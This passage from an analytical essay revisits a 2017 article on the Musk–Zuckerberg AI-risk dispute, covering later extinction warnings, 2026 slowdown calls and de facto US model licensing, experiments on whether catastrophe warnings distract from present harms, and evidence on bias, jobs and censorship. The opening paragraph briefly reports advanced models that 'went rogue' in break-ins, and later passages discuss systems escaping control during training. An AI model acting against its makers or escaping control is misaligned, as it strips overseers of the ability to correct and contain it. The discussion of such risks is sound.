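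Some of the people closest to the technology now give warnings much like Musk's. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by advanced models that "went rogue". These incidents show that a machine acting against its makers' wishes is no longer only a thought experiment, though everyone recovered from them and they do not show that an unrecoverable one is coming.

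### How Vincent covered the warnings of 2023

Vincent reported on two later warnings for The Verge, this time without joking. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Musk, that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, Vincent wrote that the letter was unlikely to affect the race between companies but was a sign of growing opposition to it, which might reach legislators. He was right about both. The labs did not pause, and by September 2026 members of Congress were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

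In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hassabis, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Vincent noted in *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’* that Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, who had not signed. He also quoted the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, who called it a "very common misconception, even in the AI community" that only a handful of people held such fears. Vincent's article of 25 July 2017 could easily have given readers that impression.

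He also reported the sceptics' argument that a technology which could not yet drive a car was unlikely to match every other human accomplishment within a few years. Driverless taxis have since weakened this example. Vincent then listed threats that AI already posed, including mass surveillance, faulty predictive policing and disinformation, and wrote that both camps agreed about them. In 2017 he had used a similar list to show that Musk was missing the point.

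Vincent called the details of the debate "often interminable" and did not say in either article whether he still thought the danger imaginary. But he now treated it as a matter of dispute among experts, as it already had been in 2017.

### What Musk and Zuckerberg did next

Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same year he signed the letter. That June he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to the pause (Mollman, 2023). James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, had already called his signature "deeply hypocritical" because Tesla had fought so hard against accountability for its self-driving software (GBH, 2023). Grimmelmann still thought a pause was a good idea.

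On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. An hour later Musk quoted it and added, "Dario is right." In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that this shocked people in the field because Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That is true only if the 2023 letter is not counted among those calls. Altman and Hassabis backed Amodei the same day. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that Hassabis had told an audience at Davos in January that a slightly slower pace might be good.

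Zuckerberg did not discuss superintelligence in 2017, but he now wants to build it. In 2025 his company, now called Meta, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, and he wrote in an open letter that the technology would raise new safety concerns. He therefore no longer treats the subject as a doomsday fantasy, but he still rejects a coordinated slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his view that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace, and that companies face "significant liability" if they cause harm.

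Liability can discourage a company from selling a faulty product, but it is much less useful against an accident that ends civilisation, because there would be nobody left to sue. Zuckerberg's answer also ignores Musk's point in Providence about firms that slow down alone. Some of Zuckerberg's own staff seem to disagree with him. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that workers at the four companies had asked the US government to help plan a slowdown.

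### Did Musk get his regulator?

The United States now has something that partly resembles the regulator Musk described in 2017. On 21 May 2026 President Trump postponed an order he was about to sign, which would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. A less demanding order in June reduced that to up to 30 days and expressly created no licence. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

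Under this arrangement, the government can say no, which is the part of Musk's proposal that most alarmed his critics, but it doesn't apply a single rule to every company, which was meant to make that power fair. In May, before the order, Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, found that officials were giving Anthropic's Mythos model closer scrutiny than an OpenAI model with nearly the same abilities. The government is also mainly worried about hacking and national security, and it steps in when a company is ready to release a model, so its checks would come too late for a system that escaped control during training.

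Amodei's proposals of 30 November are closer to what Musk described. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block training as well as release. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, like Musk, put the burden of proof on developers. They wanted labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Yet VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot. This is a serious objection to how the rules are designed, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

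China is also a difficulty, as it was for Musk's proposal. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, unless China agrees to slow down too.

Musk has become less keen on a government regulator. In an interview with The Economist in the summer of 2026, which Huamani quoted, he said that officials without deep technical knowledge would find it "quite difficult" to judge whether a company should release a model. He suggested that competitors should review each other's models for a week or two instead. Competitors would have the expertise, but they would also have reasons to delay a rival's product, or to review it leniently in the hope of the same treatment.

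All this gives some support to Vincent's advice to listen less to tech billionaires. Musk's demands have changed with his circumstances, and a reader in July 2017 would have learned more from the survey by Grace and colleagues than from either Musk or Zuckerberg. But the survey also showed that researchers took the danger more seriously than Vincent suggested. And ignoring what billionaires say does not reduce their influence over governments. According to Kahn, Musk and Zuckerberg both telephoned Trump before he shelved the May order, as part of a campaign led by Sacks to stop it. The next day the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had once helped to fund, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before their release.

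## Do warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Vincent never stated that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, though his argument depended on it. Other critics of Musk said so openly in July 2017. Oren Etzioni told Discover that Musk's "obsession" with an existential threat was "a distraction from the real concern", by which he meant the effect of AI on jobs and weapons. Martin Ford told the magazine that worries about advanced AI taking over "distract us" from nearer problems, such as lost jobs, threats to privacy, cybercrime and armed robots. He expected these to have a dramatic effect within 20 years.

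Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* makes this claim in its title. It is an extract from a news article that quotes Ryan Calo, who worked on robotics policy at the University of Washington. Calo found it "always interesting" to hear Musk talk about AI killing people "when a person died in a car he built that was self-driving". By itself, this remark accuses Musk of ignoring a danger in his own products, not of diverting other people's attention. But Calo and the researcher Kate Crawford had made the wider point in *Nature* in 2016. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), cites their article for the worry that misguided fears of AI may divert resources.

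Etzioni and Ford hoped to free attention from warnings of catastrophe, but they did not want it to go into regulation. Etzioni said that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming", and Ford also opposed immediate restrictions. Toby Walsh wanted rules for existing AI. He said Musk was right that regulation should start now, and did not complain that the warnings were a distraction.

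Vincent took a weaker position than Etzioni or Ford. He asked readers to combine Musk's approach with Zuckerberg's, which makes sense only if people can keep both concerns in mind.

### What would have to be true

The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms implies that those harms would have received more attention, and probably more money and better rules, if people had heard fewer warnings. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so the evidence can only be indirect.

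Limited attention alone doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, because someone who spends an hour reading about superintelligence might otherwise have spent it on football rather than on reading about sentencing software. The argument from limited attention could also count against Vincent's list. Raja Chatila, who chaired an initiative on AI ethics at the engineering association IEEE, told Discover that he worried more about economic growth pursued at the expense of society and the environment. On that view, a newspaper series about biased algorithms might also distract from a larger concern.

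"Attention" can mean the public's worries, the space editors give a subject, legislators' time or funders' money. Warnings might distract one of these groups and not the others.

The claim became much more common in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *Nature* published an editorial that year urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that existential risk had by then come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. The warnings were reaching a larger audience than ever before, so any distraction should have been easier to detect than in 2017.

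### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested the claim on the public in 2024 with three online experiments. They recruited 10,800 people through the research platform Prolific. The first experiment involved 3,000 Americans in February, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

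Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

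Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be confusing how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in the second experiment they asked separately about each outcome's likelihood over the next ten years and its impact. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table gives the main effects of reading the headlines about existential risk.

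| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change in rating | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
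| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines really had none. Researchers usually count a result as significant if its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the P-values upwards.

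If warnings of catastrophe distracted these readers from present harms, their ratings for those harms should have fallen. Five of the six ratings rose, though only one rise was significant. The sixth fell by 0.42 in the second experiment, which is the study's best evidence for distraction. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and would have passed it easily without the adjustment. But the third experiment, which had a larger sample, found a slight rise on the same question. Its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so it would probably have detected a real fall of 0.42.

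The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, which is strange if they took the question literally, since losing a job is not as bad as the end of humanity. A ten-point scale is probably too coarse to detect small shifts in people's priorities.

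The experiments also have a deeper limitation, because Hoes and Gilardi asked people directly about present harms, and a question about biased decisions brings biased decisions to mind. Someone distracted by a story about extinction would still say that bias matters when asked, but wouldn't think about it unprompted. Participants also read only five headlines, after more than a year of news full of warnings of catastrophe. Hoes was suitably careful when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

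### Legislators and funders

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the Zurich result comes from ratings by the public, which cannot show how legislators, editors or funders divide their time and money. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

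Events in 2023 allow a rough check of the distraction claim. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared that spring. In late October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is better evidence for the claim, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

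Funders also kept supporting work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were also more common after the spring than before it, although searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell.

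These indicators rule out a collapse of interest in present harms, but not a smaller loss. ChatGPT had raised interest in almost every AI topic, and interest in present harms might have grown more without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so the August awards may reflect earlier priorities.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, had once accepted the distraction argument. When the Zurich study appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong. He also no longer thought the argument held for policy, because campaigners on existential risk and on present harms had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

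### Which warnings make people act?

A warning can also fail because people don't act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. They surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025, using 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least persuasive of four messages.

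Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last of the six overall. People aged 18 to 24 put it fourth.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want public pressure for rules to reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But people who work on campaigns may gain from a finding that campaigns need better messages.

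The result is a bigger problem for Musk than for his critics. It suggests he was right to tell the governors that it is hard to make people feel the danger of extinction. It gives little support to the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms, because the least persuasive message is unlikely to crowd out the others. But the survey measured what people thought would make them act, not what they read, so an extinction story could still stay on the front page for days without leading to any petitions.

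Google searches followed a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May 2023 statement but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. People noticed a present harm despite more than two years of prominent warnings about extinction.

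### Can the same rules cover both?

Warnings of catastrophe compete less with present harms for attention if rules made for those harms also reduce larger dangers. Iyad Rahwan, who studies AI's effects on society, has argued that rules for today's AI can become the framework for handling more powerful systems. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead governments to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The same requirements would then apply to more dangerous models. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually merged into one political cause. They admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a superintelligence.

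Even good rules for present harms may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. An auditor can check a hiring program by comparing how it treats men and women with the same qualifications, and the company can then correct it. This works because the mistakes are visible and people can recover from them. A system that could escape its makers' control during training would need checks before anyone used it, and perhaps a rule against building it at all. Rahwan's argument is therefore more convincing about institutions than about rules. Trained inspectors with a legal right to examine a company's systems would help in both cases, but they would have to look for different things.

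### What became of Vincent's four harms?

Vincent's case for attending to present harms also depended on whether those harms were as serious as he suggested.

Later research supports Vincent's warning about prejudice in AI. In 2018, James Zou and Londa Schiebinger published an article in *Nature* whose title began "AI can be sexist and racist". Hoes and Gilardi cited it in 2025 when they described the risks of earlier AI systems as well documented. Participants in their experiments also saw bias as one of the most pressing risks, though this shows what people fear, not how often bias occurs. Vincent's word "amplify" is harder to confirm, because showing that AI makes prejudice worse, rather than merely repeating it, requires comparing a program's decisions with those of the people it replaced.

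**Unemployment.** *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap has grown steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Companies were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

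Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. Kaymak found a similar pattern in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026). Unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs.

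*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. It also found that recent graduates had not fallen significantly behind older graduates or young people without degrees. These results can all be true because many graduates work in occupations that AI hardly affects. The evidence so far contradicts the idea that mass unemployment has arrived, but it leaves open Vincent's forecast that millions would lose their jobs. If the losses come, people may first notice that employers are advertising fewer jobs.

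The payroll study also has some bearing on Vincent's warning about inequality. In occupations exposed to AI, young workers have lost ground while experienced ones have not. Where AI mainly helps people do their work, employment is flat or rising, especially for the experienced. The gap between generations is therefore growing. But employers have adjusted hiring rather than pay, and the study does not measure how income or wealth is shared across society. A 23-year-old who cannot get a first job in software may earn less for decades or may do well in another field, so it is still unclear whether Vincent's warning is right.

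**Authoritarian control.** Governments have tightened their control of the internet. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) summarises the latest annual survey by Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy. The survey found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the 16th year in a row, and that only 9.1% of internet users live in countries rated as free. Iran imposed the longest nationwide shutdown the survey has recorded, and the Russian government increased its control over internet providers.

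This supports Vincent's fear of repression but doesn't show how much AI has contributed. A government can switch off a country's internet or take over its providers without any machine learning. François Chollet made a similar point about propaganda in 2017. The problem also extends beyond authoritarian states. Freedom House still rates the United States as free, but the country's score has fallen substantially over the years, and Freedom House criticises federal authorities in its survey for mass surveillance of online activists.
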